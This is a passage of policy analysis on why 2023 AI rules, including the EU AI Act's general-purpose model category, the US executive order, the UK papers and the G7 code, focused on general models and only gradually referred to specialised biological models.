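The EU had a separate and better documented reason for choosing generality. According to the presidency's note, the Council and Parliament had both added provisions to share responsibility more fairly along the AI value chain, the series of companies that build a model, adapt it and sell products based on it. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* reports that members of the European Parliament cited the models' growing importance to many downstream applications. Generality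 is a sensible condition for that problem, because when thousands of businesses build on one model, the law has to settle what its original developer owes them. A protein generator with a few dozen commercial users hardly raises the issue. Negotiators then attached the duties on severe risk to the same category, so the rules about misuse were limited to general models for a reason unrelated to misuse. This last point is inferred from the draft's structure, since the note does not discuss specialised biological models.

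The models people were talking about in 2023 also influenced the wording, probably because drafters started with the products they knew. The White House listed four language models and an image generator. The executive order's definition of generative AI gives images, videos, audio and text as examples before adding "other digital content", and the EU announcement has a similar list.

AlphaFold 2 and the MegaSyn experiment were already public, however, and some of the instruments do refer to specialised biological models or their data. The White House commitments of July contain nothing specific to such models, but the executive order and the UK papers of the autumn both mention them, and the EU draft of December refers to biological sequences in its criteria for systemic risk. This suggests that attention to specialised biological models grew during the year. The G7 code is an exception,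 since it came out on the same day as the executive order and has no such reference.
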